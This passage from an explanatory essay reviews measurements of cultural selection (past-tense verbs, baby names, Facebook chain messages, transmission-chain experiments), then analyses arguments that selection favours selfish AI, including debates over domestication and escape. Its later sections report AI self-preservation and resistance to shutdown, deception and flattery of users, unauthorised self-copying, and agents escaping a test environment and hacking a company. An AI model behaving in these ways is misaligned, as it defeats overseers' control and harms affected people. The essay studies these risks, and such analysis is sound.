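The verb "burn" is an example. With the original grouping, the regular form "burned" already accounts for 86% of occurrences in the first period, so little change remains to detect. When the data are grouped by decade, its share rises from 36% to 62% to 82% over the first three decades, which looks much more like selection. The test can also miss selection that reverses, because a rise and a later fall average out to zero.

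Some of the difficulties were linguistic. Counting words is easy, but the researcher still has to check that two occurrences are the same variant. "Spilt" survives in the corpus mostly as an adjective, often in "crying over spilt milk", so many of its occurrences do not compete with "spilled". The last four occurrences of "telled" are in fiction, where writers used it to give a character a particular way of speaking.

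Karjus and colleagues also simulated verbs with known amounts of selection. When there was no selection, the test wrongly detected it in about 5% of cases on yearly data, as expected, but more often when they grouped the years into fewer periods. The test worked best for moderately strong selection on a form that started out rare. They accepted that the method could show general tendencies across many verbs, but advised caution about single cases.

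*Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) reanalyses the verbs with a better method, which changes the result for several of them. It rejects drift at the 5% level for at least 18 verbs, including "burn" and "spill", but drift is still enough to explain the changes in "blow" and "grow". The 2017 conclusion that chance explains most of the changes was therefore partly due to a weak test. The conclusion that selection acts on some verbs has held up.

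### When being common is a disadvantage

The verb studies look for a constant advantage, but a variant's advantage can also depend on how common it is. Conformity favors common variants, while a wish to be different favors rare ones. Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, estimated this effect without assuming its direction. They sorted names into bands by popularity and calculated, for each band, the growth rate that best explained the next year's counts. In the neutral model, all the bands would have the same rate.

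Newberry and Plotkin used American records from 1935 onwards, covering 245 million people whose names each accounted for at least 1 in 10,000 births. Names at the bottom of this range grew by an average of 1.4% a year, while names above 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6%. In between, growth fell steadily as popularity rose. They rejected the neutral model (p < 0.0001), although their data came from the same agency that had supplied Hahn and Bentley.

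The same pattern appeared in France, Norway and the Netherlands. In all four countries, names switched from gaining popularity to losing it at a frequency somewhere between 8 and 32 in 10,000 births, even though the populations differed in size by a factor of nearly 70. Agreement across languages makes it less likely that the result comes from a few American fashions.

This seems to conflict with the Australian finding that parents may avoid new names, but parents could well dislike both unknown names and very common ones. The American analysis left out names below 1 in 10,000, while the Australian one depended on names given only once.

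The averages also explain only a small part of any one name's history. At 1.4% a year, a rare name takes about 50 years to double its share, but Ashley rose much faster. Some names have advantages of their own. Biblical names did better than others at every level of popularity, and made up nearly 40% of the names in the top band but 2% of those in the bottom one. Whether a name is in the Bible does not depend on how many parents choose it, so this trait can be measured separately from the name's spread. This doesn't show why parents like biblical names, which they could choose out of faith or to honor a grandfather.

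Boys' names grew about 0.66% a year faster than girls' names. Newberry and Plotkin attribute this to parents inventing more names for girls, which reduces the share left for existing ones. The difference is probably not due to parents finding boys' names more attractive, because the ratio of boys to girls stays roughly constant, so boys' names as a whole cannot grow faster than girls' names as a whole.

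They also analysed the registrations of more than 50 million pedigree dogs from 1926 to 2005. The rarest breeds grew by 16% a year on average, while the most common slowly declined. But popularity alone cannot explain why breeds such as the Rottweiler boomed and then collapsed, because a breed could be gaining at one time and losing at another with the same popularity. Newberry and Plotkin therefore simulated owners who prefer newer breeds, with each new breed slightly more attractive than the last. The simulation reproduced both the booms and the disadvantage of common breeds, even though the simulated owners ignored how common a breed was.

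The estimated curve is therefore a correct average of how rare and common variants fared, but it does not show what people were responding to. The penalty for popularity also does not apply to all of culture. Pagel, Beaumont and colleagues (2019), in *Dominant words rise to the top by positive frequency-dependent selection*, found the opposite for words such as "sofa", "couch" and "settee". The difference makes sense, since a name is more useful if it distinguishes a child from others, while people need to share words to understand each other.

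### Tracing copies on Facebook

Records of names and verbs show totals, but not who copied whom. Data from Facebook came closest to the full measurement that memetics lacked. Before the site had a "share" button, users spread messages by copying a friend's status update and pasting it into their own, often because the message included instructions to do so. Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, studied 4,087 of these messages, which they called memes, and more than 460 million copies of them made between April 2009 and October 2011.

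One message began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. More than 470,000 people posted one version word for word, and another 60,000 posted a version that started with "thinks that", to follow the user's name. For each post, Adamic and colleagues chose as the likely source the most similar text that the user's friends had posted earlier. They measured similarity by counting the characters they would have to add or delete to turn one text into the other. They classed a post as an exact copy if it matched a friend's earlier post, and as a mutation if none of the user's friends had posted that version.

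For the health-care message, 11% of copies were mutations. At that rate, about 31% of chains would still be intact after ten copies. On average, a four-word phrase from the middle of a message's most popular version appeared in 70% of the other versions, compared with 59% for the opening phrase and 50% for the closing phrase. Users may have missed the ends when selecting the text, or added comments there.

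Adamic and colleagues then compared the popularity of different versions with a neutral model called the Yule process. Each existing copy is equally likely to produce the next one, and a fixed proportion, μ, of new copies are mutations. Older versions become more common only because they have had longer to spread. If mutations are rare, the model predicts that the inequality between versions will be about

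G = (1 − μ)/(1 + μ)

where G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all versions are equally common and close to 1 if one version has nearly all the copies. For the health-care message, μ is 0.11, so G should be about 0.80. Across the 876 messages that Adamic and colleagues could trace best, the correlation between G and μ was −0.97, and most of them were close to the model. Where they could trace fewer of the copies, the correlation was only −0.60. They concluded that most mutations made no difference to a message's success.

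A few messages did not fit, and they show likeness without inheritance. One asked users to add their place of birth, so nearly every copy was a mutation, but people from the same city produced identical texts without having seen each other's. Anyone who counted identical texts would have mistaken these for accurate copies. Adamic and colleagues could tell the difference because they knew what each user's friends had posted.

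They also looked for phrases that helped a message spread. Within the same message, versions that contained "paste if you agree" had 2.84 times as many copies on average as versions that did not, and "see how many people" had a similar effect. Versions with a taunt of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who … will" averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for versions overall. In 102 of the 144 messages with such wording, the person who introduced it had used it before in another message or had a friend who had. Versions that included stray text from the Facebook page, which users sometimes selected by accident, were only a quarter as popular.

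The same phrases were associated with success in 20 or more unrelated messages, which is stronger evidence than success in one message. But the list contains only the most successful of many phrases, so some are probably there by luck. Older versions also have more copies in the neutral model, and a phrase that was present from the start would share that advantage. An experiment that added phrases at random to new messages would show whether the phrases caused the success.

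Different versions also appealed to different political groups. The people who posted the health-care version averaged −0.87 on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Those who posted a version about government taxing and spending averaged +0.97, and those who posted one about being unable to afford beer averaged +0.22. The message reached conservatives after people rewrote it for them. Many of those changes were presumably deliberate, so selection worked on variants designed to appeal.

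The study meets much of the first challenge that Edmonds set for memetics in 2002. Software did the copying, some chains were ten or more steps long, and the researchers could compare versions. The accuracy came from the copy-and-paste function, so the study does not show that ideas in general spread this way. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) objects that the mechanism is out of date, because users can now share a post without retyping or editing it. Adamic and colleagues also chose messages with at least one version that had reached 100 copies, so the study offers little evidence about why most messages fail.

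### Chains in the laboratory

In a transmission chain experiment, researchers can control the copying that the Facebook team could only observe, and they know every source and every copy. This record helps them separate selection from consistent alteration by learners, the two causes of change that Mesoudi (2020) distinguishes in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*.

In 2006 Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar used chains of participants to test whether people pass on social information better than other kinds. The first participant read short texts and wrote down what they remembered, the second did the same with the first one's version, and so on. One text was gossip about an affair between a student and a professor. Others described everyday social interactions, one person's behaviour or the physical environment. The researchers broke each text into separate statements and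 counted how many survived. More of the gossip survived, and people reproduced it more accurately. A second experiment, which controlled for how well the texts held together as stories, found that everyday social interactions were passed on as well as gossip.

Every participant received all the texts, and nobody could choose whom to learn from. Popularity and prestige therefore could not have caused the difference, which must come from what people remembered and wrote down. Counting surviving statements also partly separates inheritance from reconstruction, because a participant is unlikely to invent the same details as the original author. The experiment thus measures a variant's advantage without using its success in the world. It covers only part of that advantage, because outside the laboratory people also decide what to read and whether to repeat it.

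Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008) used chains to study where the structure of language comes from. They invented random words for 27 pictures combining three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each participant studied the words for about half of the pictures and then had to name all 27. Their answers became the language for the next person. Each experiment had four chains of ten people.

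In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn, but mainly because they lost words. By the end, a single word might cover every picture with a certain movement. In the second experiment, if a participant had used one word for several pictures, the researchers removed the duplicates before choosing what the next participant would study. The languages then kept more distinct words and developed a structure, with one part of a word showing the colour and another the movement. A learner could name a picture they had never seen by combining the parts.

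No participant chose between rival languages in either experiment, so the loss of words in the first came from how people learned and reconstructed them. The second did involve selection, because the researchers filtered out ambiguous words. Both learning and filtering were needed to produce a system, since filtering could only remove words, and learners without it had ended up with fewer words.

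Comparing chains helps distinguish what people inherited from what they added themselves. When chains start from different random words but develop similar kinds of structure, this suggests a tendency shared by learners. The particular syllables differ between chains but persist within each one, so they must come from earlier participants. Researchers have since used the same design with language models in place of people.

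### Mistakes and remaining disputes

The successors of memetics have repeated some of its mistakes. In 2001 Joseph Henrich argued that biased learning drives the spread of most innovations, because the number of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve. He reasoned that people who worked things out for themselves would produce a curve that rises fastest at the start. But people learning on their own can also produce an S-shaped curve, if a few discover a new tool's benefits quickly, most take a middling time and a few are very slow.

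Random drift can also produce an S-shaped curve. Newberry and colleagues simulated a variant whose frequency fluctuated at random, then averaged that frequency within each of five long periods, as historians of language often do with their records. Averaging removed the fluctuations and left a smooth S-shaped curve, which linguists often accept as evidence of a force favouring one form.

A more public failure concerned religion. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on gods who punish immoral behaviour. One theory holds that belief in such gods helped societies grow by making strangers more cooperative. Using a database of 414 past societies, the team reported that these gods usually appeared after societies had become large and complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues then examined the data and code, and found that for more than half of the observations, the database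 had no information on whether people believed in such gods. The analysis had counted these gaps as evidence that they did not. Because early societies left fewer written records, this may have made the belief seem to start later than it did. When Beheim's team treated the gaps as unknown, the result reversed.

Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. They later published a revised analysis that still supported their original conclusion, so the retraction did not settle whether complex societies or moralizing gods came first. It showed that a confident result about cultural evolution could depend on one decision about missing data, and that peer reviewers at a leading journal had missed the problem. Outsiders found the error because the team had made its data and code available.

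Another criticism is that researchers assume copying and selection without testing for them. In *Culture without copying or selection* (2021), Alberto Acerbi, Mathieu Charbonneau and colleagues used simulations to show that a tradition can arise and remain stable without either, if people transform what they receive in the same direction. They built on Sperber's theory of attraction and also looked for differences that researchers could use to detect accurate copying in real records.

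The criticism applies to the verb studies. A child who has never heard "weaved" can produce it by adding "-ed" to "weave". If many children do so, "weaved" will gain on "wove" even if nobody who hears both prefers it. The frequency increment test would correctly reject drift, but the cause would be reconstruction rather than selection. The test detects a consistent change but doesn't divide it between the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation. This objection is weaker for the irregular forms, though a speaker could also invent "dove" by analogy with "drove".

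Choosing units has also remained difficult. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, argues that cultural traits work as parts of systems, so a trait's own appeal alone cannot explain its spread. Ripped jeans could suggest poverty in one decade, punk rebellion in another and ordinary fashion in a third. Sweden drove on the left until 1967 although most of its cars had the steering wheel on the left, and the mismatch may have contributed to the switch to the right. On this view, what counts as one unit depends on the level of detail a researcher chooses.

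This is a fair warning about fitness, since a single number for ripped jeans would be meaningless without a date and a place. It is less of a problem when two variants share the same setting, as "sneaked" and "snuck" do, but most of culture does not come in such pairs. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, thinks cultural cases differ too much for a single Darwinian theory to cover them. The measurements so far are consistent with that, since popularity appears to hurt names and help words, and chance may account for changes in some verbs but not others.

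### What the successors did differently

Gatherer's work on Eurovision voting had a countable unit and simulated contests for comparison, so nothing in memetics ruled out this kind of research. The later studies made a habit of it, and five practices account for most of the difference:

- Countable variants: Newberry and colleagues included every verb that met a stated rule, whether or not it was changing. They did not need to decide whether a past tense exists in the brain or on the page.
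- A null model: random copying specifies what the data should look like without selection. Even when it fits badly, as it did for Australian names, the way in which it fails suggests what to test next.
- Estimated parameters: a growth rate of 1.4% a year or a mutation rate of 11% can be too high or too low, and another team can measure it again. Blackmore's claim that successful memes drove the growth of the brain contains no such number.
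- Open data and code: Karjus and colleagues could rerun the verb analysis with the original program, and Beheim's team could find the gaps in the religion data. The Facebook study is harder to check because it relied on the company's own records of its users.
- Willingness to conclude that there was no selection: Hahn and Bentley published a paper whose main finding was that names did not need it, and Newberry and colleagues reported that they could not reject drift for 30 of their 36 verbs at the 5% level. Other researchers later overturned the first result and revised the second, which they could do because both papers had stated what would count against them.

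## Arguments that natural selection acts on machines, 2008 to 2026

In a 2008 talk, Blackmore extended the idea of the meme to machines. She described genes as the first replicator and memes, which people copy, as the second. Computers also copy information, and she argued that this information becomes a third replicator once they vary it and select among the variants without human help. She called it the "teme", short for technological meme, and later the "treme".

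She argued that information must evolve if something copies, varies and selects it, and that machines are starting to carry out all three steps themselves. She concluded that digital information will evolve in ways that promote its own spread, whether or not people benefit.

Computers remove one of the difficulties of memetics. A copied file takes its content from the original, a condition that Sperber thought much of culture fails to meet. The other two difficulties remain, because the unit could be a file, a line of code or a whole website, and the argument includes no measure of what makes one of them better at spreading than another.

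It is also hard to tell when a machine is doing the selecting. Suppose a program writes thousands of versions of a spam message, records which ones get past an automatic filter, and builds the next batch from those. Machines do all the copying, varying and selecting, but a person set up the program to make money from readers who click, and will switch it off if nobody does.

### Competition among AI systems

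In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued for a similar conclusion without relying on replicators. His paper, "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", starts from Lewontin's three conditions. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reject his conclusion but praise this starting point. Earlier predictions of machine evolution, which go back to an 1863 article by the novelist Samuel Butler, often assumed that evolution aims at progress. Hendrycks's argument runs as follows:

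1. Many AI systems will exist at once, and they will differ in their goals and abilities.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate them.
3. Some systems will spread more than others.
4. Selection will therefore act on AI systems.
5. Selection usually favours selfish traits, meaning traits that help their bearers spread at the expense of others.
6. Competition between companies and between countries will make people adopt whatever works best and hand over more decisions to it, so human choices will restrain selection less and less.
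7. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, people may lose control of them.

The first four steps require little. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as resembling its predecessors, because developers reuse designs and training data. Lewontin's loose condition of heredity allows this. The fifth step needs more accurate inheritance, so that a trait such as a talent for deception can build up over many generations.

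Hendrycks writes about individual agents, commercial products and general designs without settling on one as the unit of selection. His example of web browsers shows why the choice matters. Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft now builds its Edge browser on the same technology as Chrome. If the unit is the product, Edge competes with Chrome, but if it is the code they share, every copy of Edge adds to that code's success.

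Hendrycks's definition of fitness has the same weakness as Dawkins's measures of a tune or a shoe. He defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and writes that a system that does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition". He imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and one so embedded in daily operations that removing it would cause trouble, and expects the second to outcompete the first.

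An embedded system may still end up with fewer customers than one that is easy to remove. Suppose that customers keep the embedded system for six years and the removable one for three. Buyers are wary of getting locked in, so only 20 a year choose the embedded system, while 60 choose the removable one. Once the numbers settle, the embedded system will have 120 customers and the removable one will have 180. To predict which will be more common, Hendrycks would need to know how each trait affects new sales as well as how long customers keep each system.

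Hendrycks also considers why evolution sometimes produces cooperation. Animals help their relatives and others who can return the favour. He argues that neither mechanism would protect people, because AI systems are not our relatives and we would have little to offer systems far more capable than we are. This is plausible if selection among AI systems works as it does among wild animals, which his critics dispute.

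The closest Hendrycks's paper comes to evidence is the history of AI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. Since the 2010s, such programs have largely been replaced by deep learning, in which systems learn their own methods from data or practice. Deep learning performs better, but developers do not fully understand what the systems have learned. Hendrycks takes this as a sign that competition erodes safety. The trend is real, but an unwanted trait can spread without any advantage of its own, as opacity did when researchers accepted it to get deep learning's better performance.

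### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue more cautiously that AI systems may soon evolve without human control, not that they already do. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote a standard work on major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular life. Müller and his colleagues warn that AI could bring about another such transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of them in nearly 4 billion years.

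They use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and what makes them successful depends on conditions that nobody chose.

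The argument, which Szathmáry's institute summarises in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), has five main premises:

1. AI researchers already use evolutionary methods, and AI agents that act on their own may soon meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution.
2. Evolution tends to produce selfish organisms.
3. AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take resources that people need.
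4. Imperfect attempts to control reproduction favour whatever escapes them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.
5. An organism does not need superior intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

They conclude that evolvable AI could be dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, and that humans must keep complete, centralised control over its reproduction.

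Müller and colleagues draw on work with real computer programs as well as on biology. One of their examples, which Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites, defences and deception evolved there without anyone designing them. Tierra shows what can happen once programs reproduce freely, but its designers built it to let them do so. It doesn't show how likely commercial AI systems are to reach the same state.

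The second example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is closer to current AI development. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Here the unit is an agent's code, and each new version starts from its parent's code. Test scores largely determine which agents have offspring, so researchers can measure an agent's quality before they know how many descendants it leaves. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry calls it breeding because people chose the tests.

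A classification from research on robots helps to resolve this. *Real-World Robot Evolution* treats the question of who selects separately from the question of who reproduces. Applied to software, it gives four cases:

| | People select | Selection without people |
|---|---|---|
| People reproduce the systems | A company picks a model to build on for its next release | Engineers clone a server, along with any program on it that has escaped automatic deletion |
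| Machines reproduce the systems | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software has taken over reproduction, but people still set the standard of success. Boudry is therefore right that the system remains under human selection, and Müller and colleagues are right that people no longer perform one of their two roles.

### Culture made by machines

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that AI could also change cultural evolution without any AI system reproducing. The paper describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. In the part on culture, the units are beliefs, stories and customs, which AI systems join people in producing and spreading. According to Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI may alter which cultural variants succeed, and that it may produce new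 ones faster than societies can develop defences against the harmful ones.

Sahoo builds on this. The paper uses the word "memetic", but it takes its cultural variants from Boyd and Richerson and does not need accurately copied units. Its first premise is that harmful customs tend to disappear when they undermine the communities that practise them. The second is that AI systems can increasingly create culture, choose what people see and replace human conversation partners. Sahoo concludes that culture may stop serving human needs. In full "memetic capture", people could no longer recognise the change, because culture also shapes the wants and values they would judge it by.

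The first premise describes a weak safeguard, as Sahoo acknowledges. If selection between cultural groups takes centuries, as estimated for Papua New Guinea, it could have done little about a harmful fashion even before AI. The claim that people cannot recognise capture makes the theory hard to test, because the theory could fit whether or not people complain.

Sahoo's main example is "Sydney", an emotional and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users tried to bring it out, and journalists wrote articles about it that could become training data for later models. Researchers then found they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly. Sahoo treats Sydney as a cultural strain that spread through AI training rather than through people.

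By Sahoo's own account, however, users and journalists did much of the selecting. The models may also be alike because later ones learned from articles about Sydney, or because all of them learned from the same older stories about unstable machines. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained on text from before 2023 with otherwise similar models whose training text included the Sydney reports. Only the first explanation predicts a difference between them.

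Sahoo proposes monitoring capture with an index that combines four quantities: how much popular culture people create, how many decisions about its distribution they make, how much they interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-generated culture is. The argument does not rest on any measured value of this index. The first three quantities would measure only how much people take part. If AI-generated music reduced the human share of songs from 90% to 40%, the index would fall even if listeners still preferred the same kinds of songs. Showing that selection had changed would require evidence that different variants spread when AI systems choose.

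*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* proposes another unit of selection, a person together with their AI devices. If parents copied the contents of their devices to their children's, families could pass on both genes and data. Selection could then favour AI that helps its users raise more children.

| Argument | Unit | Heredity | Fitness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
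| Blackmore | Digital information | Copying by machines | Spread | Analogy with genes and memes |
| Hendrycks | AI agents, products or designs | Copying, modification or imitation | Degree of propagation | Analogy with animals, history of AI |
| Müller and colleagues | Evolvable AI systems | Copying with random, learned or designed changes | Human standards under breeding, successful reproduction in an ecosystem | Analogy with microbes and pests, experiments with programs |
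| Sahoo, after Kulveit and colleagues | Cultural variants | Transmission by people and AI systems, including through training data | Ability to spread and persist | Theory of cultural evolution, the Sydney case |

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as formal support for his three conditions but puts no numbers into it. The experiments with programs come closest to measurement, and they took place in settings researchers had built.

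### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many breeders have favoured meek, obedient dogs, and people often kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding.

Lewontin's conditions are not enough to show that selection favors selfishness, because they do not determine whether the selection term of the Price equation is positive or negative for that trait. Suppose that 20 of 100 AI assistants resist being switched off. If customers dislike this, each resistant assistant might have 0.2 successors on average and each of the others 1.2, so selection would reduce the resistant share from 20% to 4%. If resistant assistants instead average 2 successors each and the others 0.75, selection would raise it to 40%.

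Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. They say he shows that selection acts on AI in a broad sense that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no one chooses with a purpose in mind. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets this difference aside, saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is reasonable when asking whether selection occurs, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting what selection favours.

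They define domestication by who controls reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

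The reply also relies on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In his clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes have small effects, and success depends on an organism's own features rather than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they spread without mutating. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be less Darwinian than most living things in three ways:

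- Borrowing: companies take ideas from their competitors, so lines of descent become tangled.
- Large jumps: engineers can replace a design instead of changing it a little at a time.
- Direction: engineers have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which results to keep.

Direction is the most important of these, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say. Borrowing does not greatly hinder selection, since bacteria often exchange genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Large jumps make gradual adaptation less likely, but a company could still choose among redesigned systems.

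Both sides use design to support their case. Müller and his colleagues warn that evolvable AI could evolve faster by passing on learned traits and improving itself by design instead of waiting for random mutations. Boudry and Friederich argue that the same ability makes the process less Darwinian. In the Price equation, improvements that designers make while producing a successor belong to the transmission term. Such improvements could transform AI systems quickly, and perhaps dangerously, without selection, but the selfishness of wild animals would then be a poor guide to the result.

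Boudry and Friederich apply the same reasoning to memes. In their example, saying that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate people into breeding them by producing cute puppies adds little to the fact that breeders like cute dogs, though they do not call it false. They think the meme's point of view is useful for superstitions and tunes that people copy without much thought, and less useful for traditions that people deliberately revise. This partly answers Edmonds's question about when a memetic explanation is better than an ordinary one. Their idea comes from Dennett, who described culture as gradually becoming less Darwinian as people take control of it.

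One objection is that an intelligent AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For evolution to be the cause, selfishness would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their reply counts against Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from, but deception would be no less dangerous if an AI system acquired it in some other way, for instance because self-preservation helps it achieve almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside.

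They also agree with part of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision, blind selection could make them selfish and hard to remove. Even then, the systems might avoid blind evolution by planning their own improvements.

### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI* includes several objections to the domestication reply. Boudry answered them in his essay on magic brooms. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) presents the essay to a wider audience. He then condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* (2026).

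Müller and colleagues mainly object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect how easily people can control them, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that has allowed people to control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example is weak, because skill at chess does not help a program evade its programmer, whereas skill at planning or finding security flaws might. But Boudry is right that greater ability to escape does not by itself create a tendency to try, so Müller and colleagues need evidence that the two increase together.

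They also argue that as AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. His comparison leaves out how widely people use AI. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 100,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing the failure, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

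This is a serious problem for safety, but it does not show that selection favours such failures. If no test detects a fault and it affects nothing else that developers or customers want, selection neither favours nor opposes it. Selection will spread the fault only if it accompanies a useful trait. Boudry and Friederich mention a similar risk in plant breeding, where new varieties of potato have sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

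Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, he says, so they continue a story about a scheming machine as they would continue a love story. Real deception, in the biological sense, helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, and he thinks a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems power over people whether it comes from evolution or training.

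Boudry's claim is too strong, because misleading people can help a model leave successors. If users prefer a model that flatters them, its developer may keep that behaviour in the next version. Hendrycks made a similar point about systems that only appear useful. Boudry's best answer is that AI companies retrain models that deceive, which puts deception at a disadvantage. But companies can do this only when they detect the deception, and flattery is harder to detect than blackmail.

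Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission as evidence that the danger is close, but they accept that this did not result from evolution. A reader commenting on Boudry's second essay raised the attack of July 2026, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack is evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. It would count as feral evolution only if the agents had also produced altered copies that went on reproducing, with some variants leaving more copies than others.

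The two sides also disagree about what would happen after such an escape. Müller and colleagues compare the aftermath to antibiotic resistance, since each incomplete attempt to remove the systems would leave the most elusive ones behind. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That comparison is reassuring only while AI systems depend on people. People still run the power stations and build the computers, but if machines took over that work, a self-copying system would have less to lose from harming people.

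Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents. But he rejects the principle that Müller and colleagues use to justify urgent regulation, that we should plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. He thinks such reasoning has caused harm before, as when governments suspended a COVID vaccine over rare blood clots even though the disease caused far more clots.

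### Competition between developers

The domestication reply assumes that people can act on their preferences when they choose which AI systems to build. Competition may prevent this. Suppose a careless developer starts with a tenth of the market, and cutting safety tests increases its size relative to its careful rivals by 20% a year. It will have half the market after about 12 years. Testing across the industry will have fallen without any engineer choosing that outcome, even if every engineer acted deliberately.

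Boudry and Friederich recognise this problem and answer with examples from other technologies. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous if customers want safety, regulators are strict and companies are liable for harm.

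Those conditions are easier to meet in aviation than in AI. Crashes are hard to hide and kill the airline's own customers, so passengers have a strong reason to choose a safer competitor. A company whose AI agent damages someone else's computers may still be satisfied with the product, and the victim may never find out which system was responsible. In such cases buyers exert little pressure for safety, so most of that pressure has to come from regulation and liability.

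Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences between nuclear power and AI. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few known dangers, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI can go wrong in many ways. Boudry and Friederich expect this variety to lead to many kinds of tests, none of which would favour selfishness. AI systems are also harder to understand than reactors, but they reply that breeders did not understand their crops either. Both answers support their view that selfishness will not arise by default, but offer less reassurance about other harms, since a test discourages only the faults it can detect.

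Müller and colleagues add that there may be no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company may select for obedience, but a platform that adapts the model may select for engagement, and criminals may select for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, since thousands of people with different aims produced the many breeds of dog. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

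Boudry's point holds for traits that buyers disagree about. But nearly all buyers want AI systems that are capable and cheap, and if those qualities often come with weaker safeguards, safeguards could weaken across the market. Boudry himself compares harmful AI products to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. Smokers died in large numbers even though people controlled every step of cigarette production.

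There is some evidence that competition has the opposite effect. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who reports that newer models score better on tests of alignment (how well they follow human intentions). Rinehart also argues that the pressure to release models has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools. The scores may overstate the improvement if developers train models to do well on those tests. They also measure a trait rather than fitness, so they do not show that better-aligned models win more customers or become the basis for more successors.

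Competition therefore weakens the domestication reply as a reason to expect safe AI. It weakens the narrower argument against Hendrycks less, because an industry that neglects safety does not necessarily favour systems that pursue their own survival.

The breeder and ecosystem scenarios also have no agreed boundary between them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, consider the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. A useful measurement of competition between developers would require records of which models developers built on or imitated, how strong each model's safeguards were, and how many successors it had.

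## What AI systems inherit from one another, and how accurately

Developers can build on an earlier AI system by copying its weights, training the copy further, training a new model on the old one's output, reusing one of its prompts, or borrowing an idea from its design. In each case, what is passed on could be the unit in a claim about selection.

| Unit | What it transmits | Where variation comes from | Who makes the copy |
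|---|---|---|---|
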